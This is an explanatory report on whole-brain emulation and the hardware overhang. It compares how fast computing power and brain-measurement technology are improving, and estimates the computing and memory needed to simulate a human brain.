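# Brain emulation and the hardware overhang: why enough computing power may arrive before the knowledge to use it

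## What are a brain emulation and a hardware overhang?

Whole-brain emulation means copying a brain into software. Researchers would measure a particular brain in great detail and use the measurements to build a computer model that works the same way, and so behaves the same way. Science fiction calls this uploading. Nobody has done it for a mouse, let alone a person. It would require both a computer large enough to run the model and the knowledge of what to put in the model, and the two may not arrive together. If the computers come first and keep getting cheaper while the knowledge is missing, the result is a hardware overhang, a stock of machines that could run many emulations as soon as somebody works out how to make one.

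The field's usual starting point is Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues surveyed what had changed since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), and guess that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### Neurons, synapses, spikes and FLOP/s

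Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane, and inputs from other neurons raise or lower it. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which runs along a fibre to junctions with other cells, called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use, which is a large part of how animals learn. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, neuron counts range from between four and six in one tiny parasite to an estimated 257 billion in an elephant.

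A computer imitates all this with arithmetic. The program stores numbers for the state of each neuron and synapse and updates them many times for every simulated second. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications) per second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s. Their estimates cover point-neuron models, which treat the cell as one electrical unit without branches, and multi-compartment models, which divide it into linked parts (five here) to capture what the branches compute.

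### Simulation and emulation

The word emulation comes from computer science, where it describes software that reproduces another machine's low-level operations, so that the other machine's programs run on it unchanged. A simulation need only get the outward results right. Sandberg and Bostrom make the difference exact in a footnote. Take a system with an internal state x, which changes at each step by a rule f that depends on the input I, and which produces an output O by a second rule g:

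x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with state X and rules F and G simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs match the system's to within a tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one translation between the two sets of states (the model might store voltages in different units). The outputs then match because the model's internal state changes in the same way as the system's, rather than because of a lucky choice of G.

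Taken strictly, this would rule out emulating brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until two runs no longer resemble each other. No measurement of a brain will be perfect, so such differences are unavoidable. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that real brains work despite being full of noise. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then drift from the original, but only in ways that the original itself might have drifted.

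The roadmap also contains a looser wording, in which an emulation has all the relevant properties of the original and a simulation has only some. The difference affects a case that matters for the hardware question. Suppose a supercomputer runs a network with as many neurons as a human brain, wired at random. It reproduces nobody's behaviour, so it counts as a brain simulation only on the looser wording. Neuroscientists mostly use the looser sense, so in this report "brain simulation" means any computer model of brain activity, whether or not it copies the wiring and state of a real brain. "Emulation" keeps its strict sense.

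Zanichelli and colleagues use both words in the strict sense and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write new entries in the diarist's voice. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none, because it would include whatever stores memories in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think a diary contains too little information to determine the brain state behind it, because it is a small amount of output and a great many different brain states could have produced the same pages.

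The example combines two faults, because the diary model has the wrong internal machinery and was also trained on very little data. A model with equally wrong machinery, trained on every word a person spoke in forty years, would presumably produce fewer false memories, but the example doesn't show how far more data could reduce them. It does show that good imitation within the range of the data is weak evidence of how a model will behave outside that range.

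A model that copies the brain's causal steps counts as an emulation, but it can still predict the brain's behaviour badly if the numbers in it are wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity to measure. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom grade success by what the model does. A functional emulation produces activity of the right general kind, such as sleeping and waking states. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, and an individual emulation is recognisably one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom also list consciousness and personal identity as further grades but do not pursue them.

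### How much detail, and how much understanding

Both documents define emulation relative to a chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels. At level 1, a program handles abstract representations of information, as classic AI did. Level 4 tracks individual neurons and their spikes, level 5 adds ion channels and electrical currents within the cell, level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals, and level 11 is quantum physics. More detailed levels need much more computing power but less understanding of what the brain's parts do. Somebody who wants to replace a whole brain region with a compact program has to know what the region does.

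In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, participants settled on levels 4 to 6, though two thought that coarser models might do and two suspected that an emulation would have to represent protein complexes, at least to begin with. Experiments have not since settled how much detail is necessary, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe this as an open, empirical question. Whole-brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that details below some size matter only through their combined effect. Computer chips have this property because the exact currents in a chip don't affect a calculation as long as the ones and zeros come out right. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence in this respect.

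Emulation does not, however, require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how the brain's parts respond to signals from understanding why evolution arranged them as it did, and argue that only the first is essential. In principle, a team could emulate a brain without knowing how it thinks. They later qualify this, saying that researchers need some functional understanding to recognise which data are relevant, and some more to test whether the result is right. A great deal of knowledge is still missing, but it is mostly about the components and how they are arranged in one actual brain, rather than about how minds work.

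### What an emulation needs

An emulation needs measurements of a brain, a model that turns the measurements into equations, and a computer to run the model.

The measurements cover the brain's structure and its activity. To map structure, technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and image them, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the tracing. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which at the level of single synapses. Researchers have to measure activity in a living brain. Electrodes record the spikes of hundreds to thousands of cells, while microscopes track fluorescent indicators in far more cells, but usually too slowly to catch every spike. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the rest respond.

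The model gives each neuron a rule for when it fires, and each synapse a strength and perhaps a rule for how that strength changes. The simplest common version of a spiking neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires at a threshold. Such equations are easy enough to write, but their numbers are harder to find because a wiring map does not contain most of them. Electron microscopy shows that a synapse exists but reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that set its strength. Working out how neurons and synapses behave from their appearance and molecular makeup is called the structure-to-function problem, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider unsolved.

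The computer needs enough memory to hold all those numbers and enough speed to keep updating them. It also has to simulate a body, and possibly surroundings, so that the brain has something to sense and act on. The emulation doesn't have to run as fast as a biological brain, since Sandberg and Bostrom accept one that differs from the original in speed. The real-time factor is the number of seconds of computing that one second of brain activity takes. At a factor of 100, a minute of thought would take an hour and forty minutes to compute.

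The roadmap divides the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. The 2025 report instead divides it into recording function, mapping structure, and emulation with a body. The report treats recording from living animals as a separate part because connectivity alone does not reveal firing rates or synaptic properties, and because nobody could check the finished model against the animal without recordings.

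### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang for brain emulation exists when there is enough computing power to run an emulation, perhaps many times over, but the necessary brain measurements or model are still missing. An overhang matters because many copies of a program could run as soon as it is finished. Suppose, for illustration, that a program needs 1 unit of computing power and is finished when 1,000 units are in use worldwide. If the owners made all their machines available, 1,000 copies could run on the first day. If the same program had been finished when only one unit existed, only one copy could have run at first. With computing power doubling every two years, reaching 1,000 copies would have taken about twenty years.

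*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the clearest definition of the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. It also describes the opposite case, in which the software is finished while hardware is still expensive, so the first systems are very expensive and remain rare for a while. The definition also requires that somebody be able to divert the hardware to running AI. All 1,000 units in the example were busy with other work, and their owners would want a reason to interrupt it.

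AI Impacts had AI programs in mind, and the definition needs a small adjustment for brains because the "software" missing from an emulation is mostly data. Programs that simulate networks of neurons already exist, but nobody has a description of a particular human brain, together with the right rules for its parts, to load into them.

The term is older than that page. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the AI-focused discussion site LessWrong, dates back to at least October 2012, and a 2020 edit added a citation of Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 book chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". The entry emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with better hardware accounting for a factor of roughly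 1,000 and better algorithms for 43,000. Computers could already solve that problem slowly in 1988, whereas nobody can run a brain emulation at any speed until the data and the model exist, so AI Impacts' sense fits emulation better. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, believes that AI Impacts' sense is also the original one. The LessWrong entry doesn't support that, although Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg described a similar situation in 2010, in an argument about software arriving late, when hardware is already cheap.

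Related phrases are used even less consistently. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, a forecast on the same site, holds that the obstacle to superintelligence is now theory rather than computing power, because "We don't know how mammalian brains work." This describes a hardware overhang, but a newcomer could easily take "algorithmic overhang" to mean that the algorithms are ahead. "Software overhang" is less settled still. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds up AI capability from investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and uses "overhang" for the improvement still to come in each. In that model, a software overhang consists of software gains that nobody has made yet. A hardware overhang likewise consists of future hardware gains, which is nearly the opposite of machines already built and waiting to be used.

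In arguments about pausing AI development, "compute overhang" usually means something different again, the rapid catching-up that could follow when a restriction on training ends and developers scale up at once, as in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* and Heninger (2023), *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*

Because of this confusion, *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends that people avoid the expression or define it every time they use it. Its author asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls that idea useless, and a reply beneath it explains that "enough" has no meaning until someone specifies how good the methods are, because arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware.

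This complaint is fair for AI in general but has less force against emulation, where the brain itself determines what the machine has to compute once researchers have fixed the level of detail. "Hardware overhang" can therefore have a definite meaning here, namely computing power beyond what an emulation needs, built up while the knowledge to make one is missing. But that need depends on the level of detail, and until researchers know which level is sufficient, it could correspond to a very wide range of machines. Hardware that is more than enough for an emulation at level 4 may be too little for one at level 6.

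## Why would the hardware come before the knowledge?

The idea that the hardware will come first began in forecasts about AI. The price of computing has fallen along a fairly smooth curve for decades, so anyone can extend the curve to estimate when computers will match the power of a human brain. Software has no similar trend to extend. In the 1980s and 1990s, several writers argued that this hardly mattered, because somebody would find the right programs within a few decades of brain-level computers becoming cheap. Anders Sandberg later called this the hardware argument.

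### The hardware argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec defended the argument at length in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and he expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He thought the software would keep up because it generally had. Vision programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared after 100 MIPS. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power."

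Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI made little progress. Moravec argued that this was because AI researchers never received the extra power. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers available. Funding later shrank, the number of research groups grew, and by the mid-1980s a typical researcher had a $10,000 workstation running at about 1 MIPS, not much faster than the machines of the 1950s. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, and programs soon began to recognise speech and drive across country. Chess programs had access to large machines throughout, because computer companies liked the publicity, and they went from playing very badly in 1958 to beating the world champion in 1997.

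This is a good explanation of the stagnation, but it doesn't show that hardware is enough. Algorithms improved over the same decades, and Moravec credits the success of chess programs to a few good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the article had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about AI, but complained that Moravec hadn't tried to answer the likely objections.

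Vernor Vinge and Ray Solomonoff, whom Shulman and Sandberg also cite for the hardware argument, held more complicated views. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) relied largely on the hardware trend to forecast superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. But Vinge also expected what is now called a hardware overhang. He thought developing the software would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would appear only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

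In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and guessed that hardware equal to a brain would have cost about ten million dollars at the time. He thought the "most critical bottleneck" was a general theory of problem solving, which might take from one to fifty years. If it took all fifty, the hardware would cost less than $2,000 by then.

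By 2015 a crude test of the argument was possible. Katja Grace (2015) priced Moravec's brain-equivalent computer at about $3 an hour and calculated that in about 2009 it had become cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour. If Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution." That hadn't happened, so either software mattered a good deal or the brain does more computing than Moravec thought. This test can't be used to determine which. Grace's highest price for brain-level hardware, based on one of Sandberg and Bostrom's more detailed levels of emulation, was a trillion dollars an hour. If that price was right, the hardware was still far too expensive for anyone to have tested the argument.

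### The step from processors to programs

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, state the argument with dates. Hardware growth makes processing power beyond that of the human brain inexpensive within the next several decades, software for human-level AI probably follows within two decades, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The dates are a little different in Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog summary of the talk the two men gave, which breaks the argument into these steps:

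1. Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips, makes human-level processors cheap by, for example, 2040.
2. Cheap human-level processors lead to human-level AI within 30 years.
3. Human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems.
4. The intelligence explosion therefore happens by 2070.

The two versions seem to give the same date for the hardware, since two decades before 2060 is also 2040, but dates ten years apart for the software.

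Sandberg found the hardware forecast "pretty plausible" and noted that the semiconductor industry's own roadmap was optimistic. He found the intelligence explosion slightly less plausible. In its favor, he said that people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and that evolution did not make humans especially good at AI research. Critics usually attack the step from cheap processors to human-level AI, and he names Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers among them. They object that people can have a very fast computer without knowing how to program it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took the history of AI to show that software was the biggest bottleneck, and wrote of the right algorithms that "no-one has come close to finding them yet". He said human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he gave it better than even odds by 2100.

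Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that better hardware makes AI perform better. According to Sandberg's summary, the link was weak in many fields. Better hardware had allowed large improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had made larger datasets usable, but better software often seemed to bring larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Moravec's history weakens this comparison somewhat, because he says AI programs were stuck at 1 MIPS for the first twenty of those years and gained almost nothing from the growth.

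Sandberg's explanation is that AI research has a serial bottleneck, meaning some of the work has to happen in sequence, however many people work on it. Progress depends on rare insights. Researchers also have to design an experiment, run it and see the result before they know what to try next, and faster computers shorten only some of that. He suggests that ten thousand people working on a problem for one year probably could not beat one thousand working on it for ten years.

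That is a reasonable guess, but Sandberg gives no measurement to support it. Slow progress despite a twentyfold increase in people might equally mean that the remaining problems were harder, and that adding researchers would still help, but by less each time. The assessment also dates from 2010, before AI developers began improving their systems rapidly with much larger training runs.

If the missing insight comes last, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime. Shulman and Sandberg therefore expect a late breakthrough to come with an overhang and to be more abrupt.

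### From AI to emulation

Sandberg suggested brain emulation, which needs no theory of intelligence, as a possible way round the software problem. He thought that if researchers put more effort into scanning and the relevant neuroscience, emulation might arrive early, while hardware was still the limit. But they might get stuck on the neuroscience, and unused computing power would then accumulate in the same way, since "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too". He meant this as a warning about the unlucky case, which he still hoped would not happen.

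The serial bottleneck applies to only part of the work on emulation. Two microscopes can image brain tissue about twice as fast as one, and twice as many people can correct twice as many traced neurons, so a mapping project with enough money could finish much sooner. Learning how the appearance of a synapse relates to its strength is harder to speed up, because the choice of experiment often depends on what the previous one found. An experiment on long-term memory also has to last as long as the memory does. If a brain emulation arrives decades after the hardware for it, the delay will be due partly to the pace of discovery and partly to a shortage of money for work people already know how to do.

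### Who pays

Chip makers have customers in nearly every industry. In 1998, Moravec wrote that computing and communications had become the largest industries on earth, and he thought this explained why progress had continued despite so many predictions that it would end. He concluded that "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way." In the mid-1970s, for example, when the finest details on a chip were approaching three micrometres, experienced engineers warned in articles that components could not get much smaller. Research laboratories already had the solutions, and manufacturers paid to develop them once they were needed.

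People who simulate brains benefit from all this without paying for it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the field has moved from specialised supercomputers to graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that manufacturers developed for video games and now sell mostly for AI. A single GPU can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. The hardware would keep improving at about the same rate even if everyone lost interest in brain emulation.

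Brain measurement has no comparable market. Hardly anyone outside neuroscience wants a machine that records every neuron in a mouse, and most neuroscientists can answer their questions with much less. A few hundred people work directly on emulation. Including people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, Zanichelli and colleagues put the total at probably no more than 5,000. Much of neuroscience can also go on without producing the data that emulation needs. For example, an emulation needs both the wiring and the activity of the same individual's brain, and datasets that contain both are exceptionally rare. Zanichelli and colleagues think that dedicated research organisations and start-ups may be better suited than academic laboratories to collecting them on a large scale.

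Progress in brain mapping is partly tied to progress in computing, because mapping also uses computers. In the original wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, each neuron cost an estimated $16,500 to reconstruct. Faster electron microscopes and AI tracing software have helped bring this down to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The cost has halved about every five years, although the comparison is between different animals. That is a large improvement by the standards of most fields, but computing has improved much faster.

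### Comparing the rates of growth

Grace estimated in 2015 that the price of a given amount of computing fell tenfold about every four years. At that rate, computing power per dollar slightly more than triples every two years. Even an exact tripling would multiply it by 3^10, or about 59,000, over two decades.

How fast brain recording has improved depends on the measure. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at a time in 2008 and can now record several thousand. If that means a tenfold increase in seventeen years, the number has doubled about every five years, and another twenty years would multiply it by 16. Microscopes have improved faster. Calcium imaging, which follows a fluorescent indicator of activity, has gone from a few thousand neurons to about a million in the mouse cortex, and voltage imaging, which can detect single spikes, from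 hundreds to tens of thousands. Zanichelli and colleagues combine the methods by accounting for both the number of neurons and how often a method samples them, and find that the effective bandwidth of recording has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. At that rate, it would rise about 225-fold in twenty years.

| What is growing | Rate | Increase over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, as Solomonoff assumed in 1985 | doubles every 4 years | 32 times |
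| Computing per dollar, at slightly under the rate Grace estimated in 2015 | triples every 2 years | about 59,000 times |
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes, from the counts of Zanichelli and colleagues | doubles every 5 years | 16 times |
| Recording bandwidth across methods, from Zanichelli and colleagues | 100 times in 17 years | about 225 times |

At the modern rate, computing outgrows recording by a factor of about 260 over twenty years even on the more generous measure of recording, and by about 3,700 if one counts neurons recorded with electrodes. On Solomonoff's older assumption, computing would have grown more slowly than recording bandwidth. Grace reports that by 2009 Moravec had lengthened his forecast, apparently because he thought computing costs had been falling more slowly since 1990, but she says she knows of no evidence for such a slowdown. Raw speed also overstates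 progress toward simulating large brains. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits on mammal-scale simulations.

Which side finishes first depends on how far each has to go as well as how fast it is improving. Suppose that recording had to improve a hundredfold and computing a millionfold. At the rates above, recording would take about seventeen years and computing about twenty-five, so the data would be ready first even though computing was growing far faster. The rates support the hardware-first view only if the amount of missing data is large compared with the missing computing power.

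The number of recorded neurons is also a doubtful measure of progress. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells in larger brains to cover only a small part of the brain for the foreseeable future, so they want new work on the structure-to-function problem. An emulation project could do without most of the recordings if that problem were solved, but without a solution, even a large increase in recording may not be enough. Nobody has a growth rate for this kind of knowledge, so emulation forecasters are in much the same position as the AI forecasters who had no growth curve for software.

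### Knowing the parts and knowing the whole

The best reply to the hardware-first view is that emulation needs less knowledge than the view assumes. The view grew out of AI, where researchers were looking for the principles behind intelligence. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, emulation requires only knowledge of the brain's parts and their arrangement. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises an article by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who doubted that human-level AI would arrive by 2045. Allen listed three possible sources for the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, and the creation of something equivalent from scratch. He thought the necessary understanding was unlikely to come in time, but he listed duplication, which is what emulation amounts to, separately.

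Chalmers uses the same distinction. He regarded software as the bottleneck for AI, yet in one of his arguments that AI will eventually exist, he relies on emulation and does not mention finding the right algorithms. He argues that the brain is a machine in the same sense as other organs, a system of parts that behave and interact according to laws. Science can simulate such parts more and more closely, and a close enough simulation of all of them would behave approximately as the brain does. This supports the claim that emulation is possible without a theory of the mind. It does little to show when emulation will arrive, since Chalmers allows centuries for it. He also reports a sense that most neuroscientists found the existing forecasts for emulation too optimistic.

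Doing without the theory also requires more hardware. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too little to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a group of a thousand neurons, and somebody would first have to understand what the group does. In Grace's 2015 prices, Moravec's machine cost $3 an hour, while the one Sandberg and Bostrom thought necessary for a network of spiking neurons cost about $100,000 an hour. At the rate Grace thought prices were falling, the second machine would take about eighteen years to become as cheap as the first. A team that copies the parts because it doesn't understand the whole would therefore have to wait longer for affordable hardware, which makes an overhang less likely, or at least smaller.

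Computing has a good example of copying without understanding. The MOS 6502 is a microprocessor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors, and versions of it ran the Apple II computer and the Atari 2600 games console. Decades later, a group of enthusiasts, the Visual6502 project, photographed one under a microscope, traced the wiring from the images and built a simulation of all its transistors that can run the chip's original software. They did not have to work out what each region of the chip was for. A transistor in a chip like this is more or less a switch, so once they knew how the switches were wired together, a computer could calculate what the chip would do.

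Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording then used the simulated chip to test the methods of neuroscience, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, and studied the chip as if it were a brain and each game were a behaviour. They disabled transistors one at a time to see which games would still start, checked whether the activity of individual transistors followed the brightness of the picture, and looked for correlations and rhythms across the chip. Transistors carry out basic operations that are not specific to any game, so although some were necessary for only one of the games, it would be a mistake to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor, which is far more than anyone has for a mammal's brain, and the methods still failed to produce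 a useful account of how the chip processes information.

Together the two projects show that people can copy a machine that the methods of neuroscience can't explain. This supports the reply, but the 6502 is unusually easy to copy. Engineers knew how transistors behave long before anyone photographed the chip, so nobody had to work out what its parts do from their structure. The chip's wiring also stays the same while it runs, whereas learning alters a brain. Copying a brain would be more like working from a photograph of a chip whose components nobody had tested, and many of which rewired themselves in use.

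Even if that reply is right, an emulation still needs the right rule for each type of neuron and synapse, and usable numbers for the individual cells in one brain. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that recordings of ordinary activity often fit more than one set of numbers, so experimenters also have to switch chosen neurons on or off and see what changes. This work is slow and requires living animals. More laboratories could do more of it at once, but the computing industry has little reason to pay for it.

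Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that emulation may also require some understanding of the brain as a whole. That understanding would be most needed when something goes wrong. Engineers with a faulty simulation of a 6502 can look up what the chip is supposed to do at each step, but no such reference exists for a brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, if an emulated mouse behaves differently from the real one, the cause could be missing structural detail, too little data on activity or a bad choice of model. To find the fault among millions of neurons, researchers would have to rely on much the same methods that Jonas and Kording tried on 3,500 transistors.

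## How much computing power does simulating a human brain take?

Published estimates of the human brain's computing power range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. People disagree about how brains work, but much of the range arises because some estimate the power needed to match a person's abilities, while others estimate the power needed to copy a brain's neurons and synapses.

### Matching abilities and copying the mechanism

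In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the estimates and consulted more than 30 experts. He looked for an amount of computing that would be enough to perform the tasks a brain can perform, and he didn't require the machine to resemble a brain inside. This amount may not be the minimum. He compared the problem to planning a brick bridge over a river when the only bridge you know of there is made of steel. You could work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, though a better design might use fewer.

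Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that an upload has to include every relevant detail of the brain, while the designer of another kind of AI can use any algorithm that works. The futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed for each approach. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that he multiplied 10^16 synaptic events per second by 1,000 calculations per event to get 10^19 calculations per second for emulating the brain. He thought a thousandth of that, 10^16 calculations per second, would be enough to reproduce what each brain region does.

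A successful emulation would have the brain's abilities, so matching those abilities requires at most as much computing power as emulating the brain, and possibly far less. Low estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI are therefore weak evidence that anyone has enough hardware for an emulation.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's 100 million MIPS is an estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance. He based it on the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers know roughly what it does, which is not true of most of the brain. About 100 million light-sensitive cells in the retina pass signals through two further layers of cells and out along the million fibres of the optic nerve. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the same job with 10^9 calculations per second. He multiplied this by about 100,000 to cover the whole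 brain, which gives 10^14 calculations per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Even converting Moravec's estimate from MIPS to FLOP/s is difficult. Grace used a relationship between the two observed in real computers and got 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Sotala used a slightly different version of the relationship and got 10^11 FLOP/s, about 300 times lower.

The larger doubt is whether the program does everything the retina does. Some recent neural-network models that predict the behaviour of single neurons, including cells in the retina, use between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. If each of the million output cells needed a separate model at the bottom of that range, the retina alone would take 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these models little weight, and a large network fitted to a cell may well do more arithmetic than the job requires. He is also wary of scaling the retina estimate up to the whole brain,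 because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. For example, its signals flow almost entirely in one direction.

Comparisons of this kind are more useful for arguing against very high figures. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, discusses a claim about the energy needed to run a brain on computers that implied up to 10^22 operations per second. At the time, graphics chips running at roughly 10^11 FLOP/s could already transcribe speech fairly well. Understanding speech uses only a small part of the brain, but Sandberg thought it could hardly be as small as the one part in 10^11 that these figures would imply. This is a good argument about the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities, but it doesn't count against a high figure for emulation, because a speech program doesn't copy any of the cells that a listener uses.

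### Counting spikes at synapses

Most estimates multiply the number of synapses by the average rate at which neurons fire and by the number of operations needed each time a spike reaches a synapse. Carlsmith takes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reaching synapses per second.

Estimates of the average firing rate of neurons have fallen considerably. Several earlier authors assumed about 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain does not have enough energy for all of them to do so. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 per second would use more than the whole body does. Electrode recordings had probably overstated typical firing rates, because experimenters tend to find the active neurons.

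The number of operations per event is less certain. In the simplest model, the program uses one operation to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. At a real synapse the current rises and falls over several milliseconds, and reproducing this takes 40 operations by one published estimate. Carlsmith uses 1 to 100, so his range for the whole brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match a person's abilities, and gives a probability of under 10% that more than 10^21 is needed. He also warns that he isn't a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

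Carlsmith's number has since become a standard one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 and uses 10^16 as a unit, but notes that a computer that fast would not necessarily reproduce a mind. Neither paper adds independent evidence. The older estimates also agree largely because they come from multiplying the same few quantities, and Carlsmith notes that if this method is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

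### A worked estimate

The simplest brain simulations commonly considered use point neurons. One such model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time, or 4,000 to 40,000 per second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. For the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain, that comes to about 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

The computing power needed to simulate synapses depends on when the program updates them. A time-stepped program updates every synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. With 10^14 synapses and 10,000 steps per second, it makes 10^18 updates per second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once per second on average, it makes 10^14 updates per second.

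| | Time-stepped synapses | Event-driven synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Synapses | 10^18 updates per second | 10^14 updates per second |
| Total, at one operation per update | about 10^18 FLOP/s | about 4 × 10^14 to 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |

Both programs can describe exactly the same brain. Between spikes, the current at a simple synapse fades according to a known formula, so a program can ignore the synapse until it next matters and then calculate its current state. The difference between 10^18 and 10^15 in this example comes from the programming, not the biology.

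Published estimates differ partly because they treat idle synapses differently. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, while Carlsmith preferred 10^15, assuming that idle synapses need no computation. Carlsmith also noticed that the roadmap's figure doesn't fit the method used elsewhere in its table. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second gives 10^19.

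If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, the neurons take more computing power than the synapses, even though there are over a thousand synapses for each neuron. The program has to update each neuron thousands of times a second, while a typical synapse receives only about one spike per second. A more realistic synapse model could reverse this. At 100 operations per spike, the synapses would take 10^16 FLOP/s.

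Event-driven programs have to keep track of which spikes are due to arrive where. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that in a large, densely connected network with a lot of firing, this bookkeeping can cancel out the savings in computing. Some neuron models also change continuously, which makes them hard to run this way. But a program can update its neurons at each time step and still treat synapses as events, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate would reduce the computing by several orders of magnitude for every animal they considered.

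### Memory

Storing one 4-byte number for each of 10^14 synapses takes 400 terabytes. A time-stepped program would have to read all of these numbers 10,000 times per second, or 4 × 10^18 bytes per second, in addition to doing the arithmetic.

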